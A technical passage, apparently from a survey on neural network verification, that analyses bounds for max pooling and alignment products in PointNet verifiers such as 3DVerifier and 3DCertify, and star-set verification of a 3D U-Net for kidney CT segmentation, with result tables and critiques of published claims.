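| 512 | 5.6% | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 6.7% | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The tighter bound helps most on clouds of 256 points, where it raises the certified share by 15.6 percentage points, but that share still falls steeply as the cloud grows. On an image classifier with two small max pools, the largest reported gain was 6.2 percentage points.

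The slope of MaxLin's bound is (uᵢ − u_j)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), so it shrinks as the second-largest upper limit approaches the largest. With the randomly spread values from before, the largest of 1,024 values exceeds the next by only about 0.001 on average. Each value has a range of 0.02, so the slope is about 0.05 and the bound is almost constant, like DeepPoly's. This kind of relaxation therefore helps little on a large cloud in which many points have values near the maximum.

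The table does not show how 3DCertify's 95.7% for rotations of ±60° at 64 points would change at 1,024 points, because that test split the rotation range into 60 pieces of 2 degrees. Narrower pieces give each feature a smaller range, so more points are certain to supply the maximum, and fewer objects should fail than in the ±3° test. But checking this would take about 33 hours per object if 3DCertify's running time keeps growing in proportion to the number of points. In the 2024 box tests, its time per cloud rose from 96 seconds at 64 points to 495 seconds at 256, so one run at 1,024 points would take about 33 minutes, and each object would need 60 runs.

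One could instead deploy a network that uses only 64 points. In tests by Lorenz and colleagues, such a network classified 85.7% of objects correctly, compared with 86.1% at 256 points. But the proof would hold only for the 64 sampled points. A different sample of 64 points from the same object is a different input and needs its own proof.

More points do not always make certification harder. Mu and colleagues ran 3DCertify on five-layer PointNets with max pooling and searched for the largest radius it could prove. The average radius was 0.0079 at 64 points, 0.0070 at 512 and 0.0085 at 1,024. These networks have fewer layers than the ones in the table, so their bounds may be less loose before pooling loosens them further. The two measures also behave differently, because a small drop in the provable radius can remove most of the certificates if most objects have a radius just above the size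 being tested.

### The pooling bound in 3DVerifier

Mu and colleagues describe a different rule for 3DVerifier. When no input is certain to be the largest, their lower bound on the maximum is the input with the largest lower limit, as in DeepPoly, and their upper bound is the input with the largest upper limit.

As printed, this upper bound is not sound. In the two-input example it gives y ≤ x₂, but if x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 0, the maximum is 0.25.

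This may only be a misprint, because Mu and colleagues say they based their rule on DeepPoly's, which uses the constant upper bound of that input rather than the input itself. Anyone who relies on 3DVerifier should check which version the code contains, for example by testing the pooling step on random inputs.

An unsound pooling rule could make the certified radii too large, but it could not explain all of 3DVerifier's advantage over 3DCertify. On five-layer networks with 64 points, the average radius 3DVerifier reported was 73% larger than 3DCertify's under max pooling and still 52% larger under average pooling, which does not use this rule.

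### Averaging instead of taking the maximum

Replacing max pooling with average pooling also avoids the problem. Average pooling is affine, so linear bounds pass through it without loss for any number of points.

Lorenz and colleagues compared the two kinds of pooling under three kinds of training. Ordinary training uses the clean clouds. Adversarial training also teaches the network to classify clouds whose points have been moved slightly in the direction that most increases its error. Provable training uses IBP to bound the scores over a whole box and penalises the network when those bounds allow a wrong answer. The perturbation set was a box of radius 0.01 around every point. The certified share counts only correctly classified objects.

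| Pooling | Training | Accuracy, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 64 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Ordinary | 85.7% | 86.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Max | Adversarial | 84.4% | 85.6% | 22.2% | 3.2% |
| Max | Provable | 77.6% | 79.1% | 91.4% | 84.7% |
| Average | Ordinary | 81.9% | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | Adversarial | 80.1% | 80.7% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| Average | Provable | 72.7% | 72.6% | 85.3% | 76.7% |

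With ordinary training, average pooling did not help, even though its bounds are exact, so the max pool cannot be the only obstacle at this radius. The ReLUs also loosen the bounds, and some of the networks' answers may actually change within the box.

Average pooling has a clear advantage under adversarial training. At 256 points, the certified share was 43.7% with average pooling and 3.2% with max pooling. As the number of points rose from 64 to 256, the share hardly fell with average pooling but dropped by 19 percentage points with max pooling. Someone who can train a network adversarially, but not against interval bounds, might reasonably accept average pooling's loss of 4 to 5 percentage points in accuracy.

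### Why max pooling wins after IBP training

Provable training reverses the order, with max pooling giving both higher accuracy and a higher certified share than average pooling. Multiplying the two gives a certified accuracy at 64 points of about 71% for max pooling and 62% for average pooling.

Lorenz and colleagues explain that intervals are less precise for average pooling than for max pooling. The interval for a single averaged feature is no wider than the intervals that go into it, but precision is lost when the next layer combines several pooled features.

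In a simple example, two points lie on a line at 1 and −1, and each can move by up to 0.1. The network computes two features per point, the position p and its negative −p, and a later neuron adds the two pooled features.

- With max pooling, the first feature comes from the point near 1 and the second from the point near −1. Both pooled features lie in [0.9, 1.1], and they vary independently because the points do. Intervals put the sum in [1.8, 2.2], which is exact.
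- With average pooling, both features depend on both points, and one is always the negative of the other, so their sum is always 0. Intervals put each feature in [−0.1, 0.1] and the sum in [−0.2, 0.2].

Linear bounds would capture the cancellation between the averages, but IBP training uses only intervals. It therefore penalises a network with average pooling for wrong answers that no input can produce, and avoiding them lowers the network's accuracy. Max pooling has the same problem when several features take their maximum from the same point, but different features often take it from different points.

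Interval bounds also explain why IBP training works on large clouds. The pooled feature lies between the largest lower limit and the largest upper limit, and this range is never wider than the widest range at a single point. For example, three points with ranges [0.1, 0.3], [0.5, 0.7] and [0.6, 0.8] give a pooled range of [0.6, 0.8]. If training keeps the range narrow at every point, the pooled range is also narrow, however many points there are. Lorenz and colleagues certified 94.9% at 2,048 points, a higher share than at 64 or 256 points.

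When a network has been trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), a tighter pooling bound may not certify any more objects. Xiao and colleagues tested an IBP-trained PointNet on 64-point inputs, and DeepPoly, 3DCertify and Ti-Lin each certified 88.3% of the objects. DeepPoly took 29 seconds per object, Ti-Lin 33 and 3DCertify 175.

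## Bounding the matrix products in alignment networks

The rules for bounding ordinary layers assume fixed weights. In an alignment step, the verifier has only a range for each weight, because PointNet computes the matrix from the same perturbed cloud that it then multiplies by that matrix. The alignment network is itself a small PointNet, which Qi and colleagues built from shared layers of 64, 128 and 1,024 neurons, a max pool over all points and two fully connected layers. The bounds on the matrix are therefore already loose before the multiplication, because bounding the network's ReLUs and max pool loses precision.

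In a one-dimensional example, suppose a point lies at x, between 0.9 and 1.1, and an alignment network tries to restore the object's standard size by multiplying x by m = 2 − x. The product is 1 − (x − 1)², which stays in [0.99, 1], so the alignment removes nearly all the variation. Interval arithmetic treats x and m as independent and gives [0.81, 1.21], which is twice as wide as the range of x even though the alignment actually narrows that range.

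Linear bounds can keep the link, but the product of two linear functions is quadratic. So a verifier that works with linear functions has to replace each product with linear lower and upper bounds.

### Four linear bounds on a product

Let x lie in [l_x, u_x] and y in [l_y, u_y]. The differences x − l_x, u_x − x, y − l_y and u_y − y are never negative, so multiplying a difference in x by a difference in y never gives a negative number. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, for example, gives the first bound below, and the other three combinations give the rest:

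- xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y
- xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y
- xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y
- xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y

For x in [1, 2] and y in [−1, 1], the lower bounds on the product xy are −x + y + 1 and x + 2y − 2, and the upper bounds are x + y − 1 and −x + 2y + 2. At x = 1.5 and y = 0, where the product is 0, both lower bounds equal −0.5 and both upper bounds equal 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] at every point.

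If the verifier keeps the first lower bound and the first upper bound, the gap between them is (u_y − l_y)(x − l_x). This is zero at x = l_x and equals the product of the two widths at x = u_x. At the midpoint it is half that product, which is (1 × 2)/2 = 1 in the example. Halving both ranges divides the gap by four, whereas halving the range of an unstable ReLU only halves its gap. Splitting the perturbation set into smaller pieces should therefore tighten the bounds on alignment steps particularly quickly.

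The gaps add up when the network sums the products. Each entry of PointNet's feature transform is a sum of 64 products. If every feature and every matrix entry has a range of width 0.1, each product has a gap of 0.005 at the centre, and the sum has a gap of 0.32. With widths of 0.5, the sum has a gap of 8. The 3 × 3 transform is much easier to bound because each new coordinate is a sum of only three products. If the coordinates have ranges of width 0.02 and the matrix entries have ranges of width 0.1, the gap is 3 × 0.02 × 0.1/2 = 0.003, which is small compared with the movement of the point.

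### How 3DVerifier crosses the product

Mu and colleagues designed 3DVerifier to handle alignment networks. It works as follows.

1. Choose a radius ε. Inside each block of ordinary layers, substitute backwards to the input, as CROWN does, so that every feature and every matrix entry has a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the point coordinates.
2. Compute the numerical range of each factor from these bounds.
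3. At the alignment step, bound each product with the first lower and first upper bound from the list above. The ranges give the coefficients directly, so no search is necessary.
4. Replace the two factors in these bounds with their own linear bounds from step 1, choosing the lower or upper one according to the sign of the coefficient, and add up the products. The aligned features now have bounds that are linear in the coordinates. This is a forward step, because it builds on stored results.
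5. For every later layer, substitute backwards only as far as the alignment step, then insert the stored bounds from step 4 and jump straight to the input.
6. If the correct class's score minus the rival's has a positive lower bound, increase ε. Otherwise decrease it. Mu and colleagues start this binary search at 0.05 and allow ten rounds.

Their worked example has inputs p₁ in [0, 2] and p₂ in [−1, 1]. One neuron computes m = ReLU(p₁ + p₂) + ReLU(p₂ − p₁), and the network multiplies m by p₁, as a small version of the alignment step. Backward substitution gives p₁ + p₂ ≤ m ≤ 0.5p₁ + p₂ + 1.5, so m lies in [−1, 3.5]. The product bounds are then −p₁ ≤ p₁m ≤ 2m − p₁ + 2. Substituting the upper bound on m turns the right-hand side into 2p₂ + 5, so the product lies in [−2, 7].

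The true range is [0, 6]. The lower bound is loose because the linear bound allows m to reach −1, even though m is a sum of two ReLUs and cannot be negative. A verifier that also kept the interval bound m ≥ 0 would get the exact minimum of 0. Combining interval and linear bounds before an alignment step takes little computation, so it seems worth doing.

### What 3DVerifier takes from transformer verification

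Transformers multiply varying quantities too. A self-attention layer scores each pair of positions by multiplying features of one by features of the other, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average features. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) derived the closed-form product bounds that 3DVerifier uses and proved that they have the smallest average gap over the rectangle. An earlier method had found such bounds by gradient descent, separately for each product.

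The combination of forward and backward steps also comes from Shi and colleagues. On a small transformer for restaurant reviews, a purely backward method took 141 seconds and certified an average ℓ₁ radius of 3.74. A purely forward one took 13 seconds but certified only 2.17. The combination certified 3.73 in 24 seconds.

That saving may not carry over fully to point clouds. Shi and colleagues changed only one or two words of a sentence, so the bounds they stored had few coefficients. In a point cloud, every point moves. A 64 × 64 transform on 1,024 points produces 65,536 features, each of which can depend on all 3,072 coordinates. Storing the lower bounds alone could take about 0.8 gigabytes.

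The second pair of lower and upper bounds has the same average gap as the first, but either pair can be better for a particular network and input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) therefore uses a weighted average of the two lower bounds and another of the two upper bounds. Any such average is still a sound bound, and an optimiser can adjust the weights until the proof succeeds.

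In the one-dimensional alignment example, the two upper bounds on the product are 0.81 + 0.2x and 1.21 − 0.2x. Each reaches 1.03 at one end of the range. Their average is 1.01 for every x in the range, so the verifier can bound the product within [0.99, 1.01] instead of [0.99, 1.03].

On six-layer text transformers, Liu and colleagues certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as with the fixed pair, but on one-layer transformers they gained little or nothing. PointNet has only two alignment steps, so its gain may be closer to that of a shallow transformer.

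A verifier can also represent the product exactly. *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) uses polynomial zonotopes, sets whose generators can have products and powers of weights as coefficients. If x = 1 + 0.1α and m = 1 − 0.1α, such a set stores their product as 1 − 0.01α². However, multiplying a set with h₁ generators by one with h₂ gives on the order of h₁h₂ generators. A box around 1,024 points has 3,072 generators, so one alignment step could produce about 9.4 million unless the verifier merges some of them and accepts looser bounds.

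### Results without alignment networks

Mu and colleagues tested 3DVerifier on 100 random ModelNet40 objects. They first removed the alignment networks to compare 3DVerifier with 3DCertify. The table shows average ℓ∞ radii and the time for one step of the binary search. The attack column gives the smaller of the average distances found by two gradient-based attacks, CW and PGD.

| Points, pooling, layers | 3DVerifier | 3DCertify | Attack | Time, 3DVerifier | Time, 3DCertify |
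|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, average, 5 | 0.0122 | 0.0080 | 0.0222 | 0.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 64, average, 9 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 | 0.0166 | 8.9 s | 92 s |
| 64, max, 5 | 0.0137 | 0.0079 | 0.0222 | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 64, max, 9 | 0.0051 | 0.0036 | 0.0201 | 8.3 s | 51 s |
| 512, average, 5 | 0.0104 | 0.0063 | 0.0221 | 15 s | 100 s |
| 512, max, 5 | 0.0108 | 0.0070 | 0.0243 | 7.7 s | 19 s |
| 1,024, max, 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0085 | 0.0345 | 14 s | 21 s |

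3DVerifier was faster than 3DCertify in every case, but by at most a factor of ten, so Mu and colleagues exaggerate when they claim an "orders-of-magnitude improvement". Its radii were also 29% to 73% larger. This difference is puzzling for average pooling, because both tools represent the pool exactly and their papers describe the same ReLU bounds. It may be because Mu and colleagues state their objective for a single rival class, whereas 3DCertify has to rule out all 39.

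The attacks changed the network's answer at distances 1.6 to 3.9 times the certified radius. For ℓ₁ perturbations, which 3DCertify does not support, the ratio was far larger. On the five-layer max-pooling network with 64 points, 3DVerifier certified an ℓ₁ radius of 0.065, while the closer attack changed the answer only at a distance of 3.1.

### Results with alignment networks

No other verifier could handle the networks with alignment, so Mu and colleagues compared 3DVerifier only with the CW attack. The layer counts now include the alignment network's layers.

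| Points, pooling, layers | Average radius | Smallest radius | Average attack distance | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, average, 5 | 0.341 | 0.021 | 0.727 | 0.1 s |
| 64, average, 13 | 0.248 | 0.012 | 0.792 | 24 s |
| 64, max, 9 | 0.541 | 0.007 | 0.846 | 4.3 s |
| 64, max, 13 | 0.122 | 0.027 | 0.218 | 24 s |
| 512, max, 9 | 0.109 | 0.0003 | 0.693 | 56 s |
| 1,024, average, 9 | 0.406 | 0.017 | 0.721 | 129 s |
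| 1,024, max, 9 | 0.374 | 0.001 | 0.758 | 128 s |

These radii are surprisingly large. For nine layers, max pooling and 64 points, the average is about 100 times the radius without alignment. If the objects fit in a sphere of radius 1, this average would let every coordinate move by more than half the object's radius. If the points of a chair and a lamp can be paired so that no coordinate differs by more than 1, the cloud halfway between them is within 0.5 of both. The two radii cannot both exceed 0.5, because the network would then have to classify that cloud as both a chair and a lamp. Many pairs of objects should match this closely, so radii above 0.5 cannot be common at that scale.

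The attack distances are also about 40 times larger than before, which suggests that the two experiments used different coordinate scales. In any case, the figures do not show that alignment networks make PointNet more robust.

The first row contains a more serious inconsistency. Its smallest certified radius is 0.021, yet the attack changed an answer at a distance below 0.02. If both figures come from the same objects, at least one certificate is false. The inconsistency could come from a misprint or from different samples. It could also be a real error, because the alignment network in the published layer list has a max pool, and the printed rule for max pooling is unsound.

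The networks that Mu and colleagues call full PointNets also appear to lack the harder alignment step. The 13-layer version has a reported 645,425 trainable parameters, which matches a network with a single alignment network that outputs a 3 × 3 matrix, if the alignment network's last hidden layer has 128 neurons instead of the 512 listed. Outputting a 64 × 64 matrix would take more than 500,000 parameters in the output layer alone. So 3DVerifier has probably shown that a verifier can bound three products per coordinate, but not that it can bound 64 per feature.

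### What removing the alignment networks costs

In Qi and colleagues' tests, PointNet lost 2.1 percentage points of accuracy without its alignment networks. Keeping only the 3 × 3 transform recovered 0.8 points, and keeping only the 64 × 64 transform recovered 0.3. Without the orthogonality penalty, the 64 × 64 transform alone was 0.2 points less accurate than no alignment.

Mu and colleagues report a larger effect. Their 13-layer network reached 81.3% training accuracy with alignment, compared with 74.1% for a network of similar depth without it. But training accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy on new objects. Lorenz and colleagues reached 85.7% test accuracy without alignment, using only 64 points per object. That is higher than all but one of the test accuracies that Mu and colleagues report with alignment.

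For someone who needs a proof, giving up about two percentage points of accuracy is probably the better choice. If the objects arrive in varied poses, a reasonable compromise is to keep the 3 × 3 transform, which needs only 9 products per point, and drop the 64 × 64 one.

### Networks that choose neighbours

Unlike PointNet, many later networks combine nearby points to recognise local shapes. PointNet++ applies small PointNets to groups of neighbouring points. DGCNN, a graph network, connects each point to its nearest neighbours and combines features along the connections. A point cloud has no built-in connections, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) notes, so graph networks must build the graph from the points' positions.

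The network's output jumps when a point's nearest neighbour changes. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 0.50 on one side and the next nearest is at 0.51 on the other, a movement of just over 0.01 can replace one with the other, and the new neighbour's features may be completely different. A bound computed for a fixed set of connections does not cover this change.

Such switches are common. Suppose 1,024 points lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1 and each point may move by up to 0.01, so the distance between any two points may change by up to 0.02. If the network uses the 20 nearest neighbours, simple bounds on the distances show that about 15 are certain to stay in the group. The remaining 5 places could be filled by any of about 11 other points, which gives 462 possible groups for a single point.

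*Verifiability and Predictability* (2019) addresses this problem in measuring how PointNet++, DGCNN and other networks process information. Adding noise changed each point's neighbours, so the paper kept the same neighbours throughout. A verifier cannot do that, because the deployed network would recompute them.

For a group that ends in a max pool, a sound interval is still easy to find. The pooled feature is at most the largest upper limit among the 26 possible neighbours and at least the largest lower limit among the 15 certain ones. This might work for one layer, but DGCNN chooses new neighbours in each layer by comparing features instead of positions, so more points become possible neighbours as the bounds on the features widen. PointNet++ has a similar difficulty with its group centres. It picks them one at a time, always taking the point farthest from those already picked, so one different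 choice can change all the later ones.

The closest existing method is again that of Ladner and colleagues, who verify graph networks when some connections may or may not exist. They give each uncertain connection a weight between 0 and 1, which covers both cases. But the number of generators can grow with the cube of the number of uncertain connections in every layer. With 11 uncertain neighbours for each of 1,024 points, that cube is about 1.4 trillion. The weights would also allow all 11 neighbours to be present together, although only 5 places are free. Tumlin and colleagues list graph layers among those NNV supports, but they list no operation that selects neighbours.

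*GAAFormer* (2026), which presents a network that cleans and densifies point clouds, tests how attention groups change when parts of a cloud are removed. One common grouping method sorts the points along a Morton curve, which tends to keep nearby points close together in the list, and cuts the list into groups. With this method, the removal changed the groups for 66.9% of the positions away from the removed parts. Groups based on fixed windows of coordinates did not change. Fixed windows should also suit a verifier better, since only points near a window's edge can switch groups when they move.

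### Attention between points

Point transformers add self-attention, so they multiply varying quantities in every layer. Computing the scores for attention between all pairs of 1,024 points, with 64 features each, takes about 67 million products. Restricting attention to nearby points reduces this number but brings back the problem of choosing neighbours. Some designs combine attention and neighbour selection more closely. For example, *Unlocking Hidden Potential in Point Cloud Networks with Attention-Guided Grouping-Feature Coordination* (2025) adds attention to the grouping stage.

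Results on text suggest that the bounds loosen quickly with depth. Shi and colleagues tested transformers by changing one word in a restaurant review. With one layer, the average certified ℓ₂ radius was 48% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer, and with three layers it was 7%. A point cloud would be harder still, because all the points can move at once.

In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues expected that future verifiers could certify the more complex networks built on PointNet. As of 2026, nobody seems to have published a sound verifier for PointNet++, DGCNN or a point transformer.

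## Passing sets of volumes through 3D convolutions

3D convolutional networks multiply activations only by fixed weights, and each output always depends on the same neighbouring voxels. They therefore do not have the two problems that make alignment networks and graph networks so hard to bound. A verifier based on star sets can use the same mathematics for volumes as for images, with one more dimension in the centre and generators.

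Two groups published this extension in 2025. In April, Sasaki and three colleagues presented VideoStar in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, and NNV now includes it as VolumeStar. Stuart and Duggirala developed TensorStar for their kidney verifier.

### One more dimension

*Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks* (Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio, 2026) describes a VideoStar as an anchor video, a set of generator videos and linear constraints on the generators' coefficients. The anchor is the centre of the star set. The arrays have the height, width and channels of an ImageStar, plus a fourth dimension for the frames of a video or the slices of a scan.

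Suppose one voxel in the middle of a scan may change by up to 0.01. The centre of the set is the scan, and the only generator is a volume with a 1 at that voxel and 0 everywhere else, multiplied by a number between −0.01 and 0.01. After a 3 × 3 × 3 convolution, the generator holds the filter's 27 weights in a block around the voxel. If one of those weights is 0.2, the output voxel at that position can change by up to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.

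A verifier could also flatten the volume into a vector and treat the convolution as an ordinary matrix. For a volume of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, that would take more than a billion multiplications per generator, compared with fewer than 900,000 for the convolution. VeriVITAL, the Vanderbilt University group that develops NNV, therefore keeps the arrays in their original shape.

Putting the dimensions in the wrong order can cause errors. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* puts the channels third and the slices fourth, whereas VeriVITAL's guide to medical imaging reverses them. In the wrong order, the filter would slide along the channels instead of the depth. A test run with a perturbation of size zero would reveal the mistake.

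### The memory for one generator per voxel

If every voxel may change independently, the set needs one generator per voxel, and each generator is a whole volume. With N voxels, one channel and four bytes per number, the generators take 4N² bytes. If only 50 voxels may change, the generators take 200N bytes.

| Input | Values | Memory, every value varies | Memory, 50 values vary |
|---|---|---|---|
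| 28 × 28 image | 784 | 2.5 MB | 0.16 MB |
| 32 × 32 × 32 volume | 32,768 | 4.3 GB | 6.6 MB |
| 128 × 128 × 128 volume | 2,097,152 | 17.6 TB | 419 MB |

Doubling the resolution of a volume along each side multiplies the memory for a full set by 64, compared with 16 for an image. The first convolution usually increases the memory further, because it produces many channels. With 32 output channels, the 4.3 gigabytes become 137.

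Storing only the non-zero numbers saves memory in the early layers, as it does for linear bounds. Perturbing fewer voxels saves memory more reliably, because a voxel that cannot change needs no generator. Several voxels can also share one generator if they change together.

A small input set does not necessarily stay small, because each unstable ReLU adds a generator of its own.

### A ReLU on one voxel

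Stuart and Duggirala illustrate the ReLU step with the same numbers as the pixel example for ImageStars. One voxel has the value −1 + α, where α lies between −2 and 2.

1. It finds the voxel's range, which is [−3, 1], so the ReLU is unstable.
2. It sets this voxel to 0 in the centre and in the generator for α.
3. It adds a new generator with a 1 at this voxel and 0 everywhere else. The new generator's weight, β, stands for the output of the ReLU.
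4. It adds the three constraints of the triangle, β ≥ 0, β ≥ −1 + α and β ≤ (α + 2)/4.

The other voxels keep their dependence on α. If a voxel's range is entirely below zero, the verifier sets that voxel to 0 in the centre and in every generator.

Stuart and Duggirala's general formula for the last constraint leaves out the lower end of the range. In the example, it would give β ≤ (−1 + α)/4. This upper bound is negative whenever α is below 1, so together with β ≥ 0 it would wrongly exclude most of the inputs. Their worked example uses the correct constraint, so the omission is probably a misprint.

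### Why each ReLU may need two linear programs

In the example above, the range is easy to find because only α affects the voxel. Deeper in the network, a voxel depends on many weights, and the constraints from earlier ReLUs limit which combinations of those weights are allowed.

Suppose a voxel in the next layer has the value 0.4 − 0.25α + β. If α and β could vary independently, its range would be [−0.1, 1.9], and its ReLU would need another new weight. But the lowest value requires α = 2 and β = 0, which the constraint β ≥ −1 + α rules out. Under the constraints, the range is [0.15, 0.9]. The value is always positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the set needs no new weight.

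Finding these two limits takes two linear programs, one for the smallest value and one for the largest. A layer with a single channel of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels can need 65,536 of them. Stuart and Duggirala's network has about 460,000 ReLUs, so it can need about 920,000. *NNV* (2020) noted that even for image networks, ReLU and max pooling layers took most of the computation time.

A verifier can avoid many of these linear programs by first computing the range as if the weights were independent, which takes very little time. If that range does not include zero, the ReLU is stable and the verifier can skip both programs.

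Stuart and Duggirala also describe a relaxation that could avoid linear programs. It replaces the triangle with a parallelogram by making the lower boundary parallel to the upper edge. In the one-voxel example, the constraints become 0.25(α − 1) ≤ β ≤ 0.25(α + 2). The parallelogram has twice the area of the triangle and lets β fall to −0.75, although a ReLU's output is never negative. But β now equals 0.25(α − 1) plus an independent amount between 0 and 0.75. If the weights at the input vary independently, all the later ones do too, and the verifier can find every range by adding up absolute values. The faster calculation could justify the looser approximation for a network on which the linear programs take days.

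### Upsampling and skip connections

A U-Net shrinks the volume so that later filters cover larger structures, then enlarges it with upsampling convolutions to label every voxel. With a 2 × 2 × 2 filter, each voxel becomes a block of eight, each equal to the original value times one filter weight. If a voxel is 3 + α, a filter weight of 0.5 turns it into 1.5 + 0.5α and a filter weight of −1 turns it into −3 − α. The operation is affine, so star sets pass through it exactly, and all eight voxels still depend on the same α. Each generator then takes eight times as much memory per channel.

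A skip connection appends the saved output of an early layer to the upsampled volume as extra channels. The ReLUs in between have added new weights, so the two sets have different numbers of generators. Stuart and Duggirala describe two ways to join them.

The first method keeps each weight's identity. The verifier joins the two generators that belong to the same weight and fills in zeros where the earlier set has no matching generator. The second method renames the weights in the saved copy and copies their constraints. Both methods are sound, but renaming loses the connection between the copies. Suppose both copies contain a voxel with the value α, again between −2 and 2, and the next convolution subtracts one from the other. The first method gives the correct difference, which is always 0. The second renames α to γ in the saved copy, so the difference becomes α − γ, which can lie anywhere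 in [−4, 4].

A second apparent disadvantage of renaming is that it adds the two generator counts together. Stuart and Duggirala still use it because it lets them drop the many generators that contain only zeros, which speeds up the array operations.

### Verifying a kidney segmentation network

Stuart and Duggirala trained their 3D U-Net on 30 cases from KiTS, a public collection of kidney CT scans. They used only ReLU activations and removed the pooling layers, so the network contains only the operations described above. They report a final loss below 0.001 but do not report accuracy on new patients.

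They tested three kinds of perturbation on three scans, numbered 35, 36 and 37, with intensities from 0 to 255.

- Darkening changes every voxel brighter than a threshold, with one generator for each. A parameter ε sets how far each voxel can vary.
- A patch replaces the intensities in a small block with values between 100 and 102. A patch of size 3 should contain 27 voxels, but its set starts with only three generators, so the voxels probably share weights.
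- Beam hardening lowers the intensity most at the centre of a slice and less towards the edges, with a single generator for the whole pattern.

Of 38 runs, 31 finished, four were still running after a week and three ran out of memory. The table shows a selection.

| Scan | Perturbation | Generators at start | Generators at end | Voxels proved to change | Undecided voxels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
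| 35 | Darkening above 240, ε = 0.005 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 44 min |
| 35 | Darkening above 180, ε = 0.015 | 6 | 502 | 5 | 1 | 4 h 22 min |
| 35 | Darkening above 128, ε = 0.005 | 50 | 1,016 | 41 | 1 | 35 h 20 min |
| 35 | Darkening above 128, ε = 0.01 | – | – | – | – | over a week |
| 35 | Patch of size 1 | 1 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 45 min |
| 35 | Patch of size 3 | 3 | 613 | 26 | 3 | 17 h 38 min |
| 36 | Patch of size 3 | 3 | 1,118 | 39 | 3 | 159 h 7 min |
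| All | Patch of size 5 | 5 | – | – | – | over a week |
| 35 | Beam hardening by 50 to 51 units, one slice | 1 | 821 | 18 | 1 | 18 h 1 min |
| 36 | The same | 1 | 1,278 | 27 | 1 | 83 h 31 min |
| 37 | The same | 1 | 837 | 25 | 0 | 15 h 12 min |
| All | Beam hardening by 50 to 150 units, several slices | – | – | – | – | out of memory |

Every run took at least 43 minutes, even with one varying voxel and only about 17 unstable ReLUs, judging by the number of new generators. The program seems to solve both linear programs for every ReLU, at about 350 per second. A quick range check beforehand would probably remove most of this time. Without one, a network with the same layers would take about two days on scans of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, because it would have 64 times as many ReLUs.

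In longer runs, the linear programs themselves become harder. Each has one variable per generator and three constraints per unstable ReLU encountered so far. On scan 36, increasing the patch size from 1 to 3 multiplied the final number of generators by about 19, from 58 to 1,118, and the running time by about 200.

Parallel computing cut the total time for the 11 runs by a factor of ten, but the speed-up was uneven. Nine runs became only seven to nine times faster, while the slowest run's time fell from 38 hours to two.

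The memory failures came from sets that start with a single generator, so the size of the input set cannot explain them. Stuart and Duggirala suggest that either the growing TensorStar or the linear programs filled the memory. The linear programs look more likely. With 20,000 generators, the TensorStar would take at most about 37 gigabytes, because no layer can have more than 460,000 ReLUs. Storing every coefficient of a linear program with 20,000 variables and 60,000 constraints takes about 9.6 gigabytes in double precision. If each of the machine's 32 cores builds its own copy, the copies need more than 300 gigabytes, and the machine had 256.

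### Voxels that change and voxels left undecided

At the output, the verifier has a lower and an upper bound on each voxel's score. If both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the network gives the voxel the same label for every scan in the set, and one can compare this label with the network's label for the original scan.

- If the labels agree, no scan in the set changes the voxel's label.
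- If they differ, every scan in the set changes it. Stuart and Duggirala call such voxels provably misclassified, although the comparison is with the network's own earlier answer and not with a doctor's.
- If the bounds lie on different sides of the threshold, the voxel is undecided.

No finished run left more than 3 of the 32,768 voxels undecided, so the limiting factor on these narrow sets was computation, not loose bounds. But only three of the 31 finished runs proved that every label stays the same, and all three were on scan 36 with one bright voxel darkened.

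In their abstract, Stuart and Duggirala write that perturbing less than 3% of the input voxels can cause up to 20% of the output voxels to be misclassified. Taken literally, 20% would be about 6,500 voxels. The largest number of proved changes in any run is 41, or 0.13% of the output.

The 20% makes sense only relative to the kidney, which fills roughly 75 to 175 voxels in these scans. Stuart and Duggirala define fragility as the number of voxels whose label can change, divided by the number of kidney voxels. The claim probably refers to beam hardening on scan 36, where they report a fragility of 0.19. One slice holds 3.1% of the voxels, and beam hardening leaves the slice's edges unchanged, which fits "less than 3%". Beam hardening on scan 37 has a higher fragility of 0.33, so 20% is not the maximum.

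These percentages are rough. The number of kidney voxels in the original scan should be the same in every run, but it varies from 158 to 173 for scan 35 and from 125 to 152 for scan 36.

The voxels that provably change do so for every scan in the set, so running the network on any one of those scans would find them all without a verifier. The verifier adds a proof that nearly all the other voxels keep their labels throughout the set. For beam hardening on scan 35, the proof covers all but 19 voxels. Some of the changes on beam-hardening sets appeared in slices that the perturbation had not touched, so checking only the perturbed slice would have missed them.

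Stuart and Duggirala describe darkening as lowering a voxel's intensity by a fraction between 0 and ε. The resulting set of scans includes the original, on which no label changes, so no voxel's label could change in every scan in the set. Yet they report such changes in most of the darkening runs, so the results need a different reading from the one the name suggests.

The paper's numerical example explains the contradiction. With ε = 0.005, a voxel of intensity 200 can take values between 0 and 1, so it turns almost black instead of losing at most one unit. The encoding does the same, since it erases each bright voxel from the set's centre and adds back at most a fraction ε of its intensity. This also explains why tripling ε left the number of changed labels the same, while erasing more voxels raised it. On scan 35, erasing 1, 4, 6 and 50 voxels changed 1, 5, 5 and 41 labels. The results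 therefore show what happens when bright voxels disappear, but provide little evidence about slight darkening.

### Videos of handwritten digits

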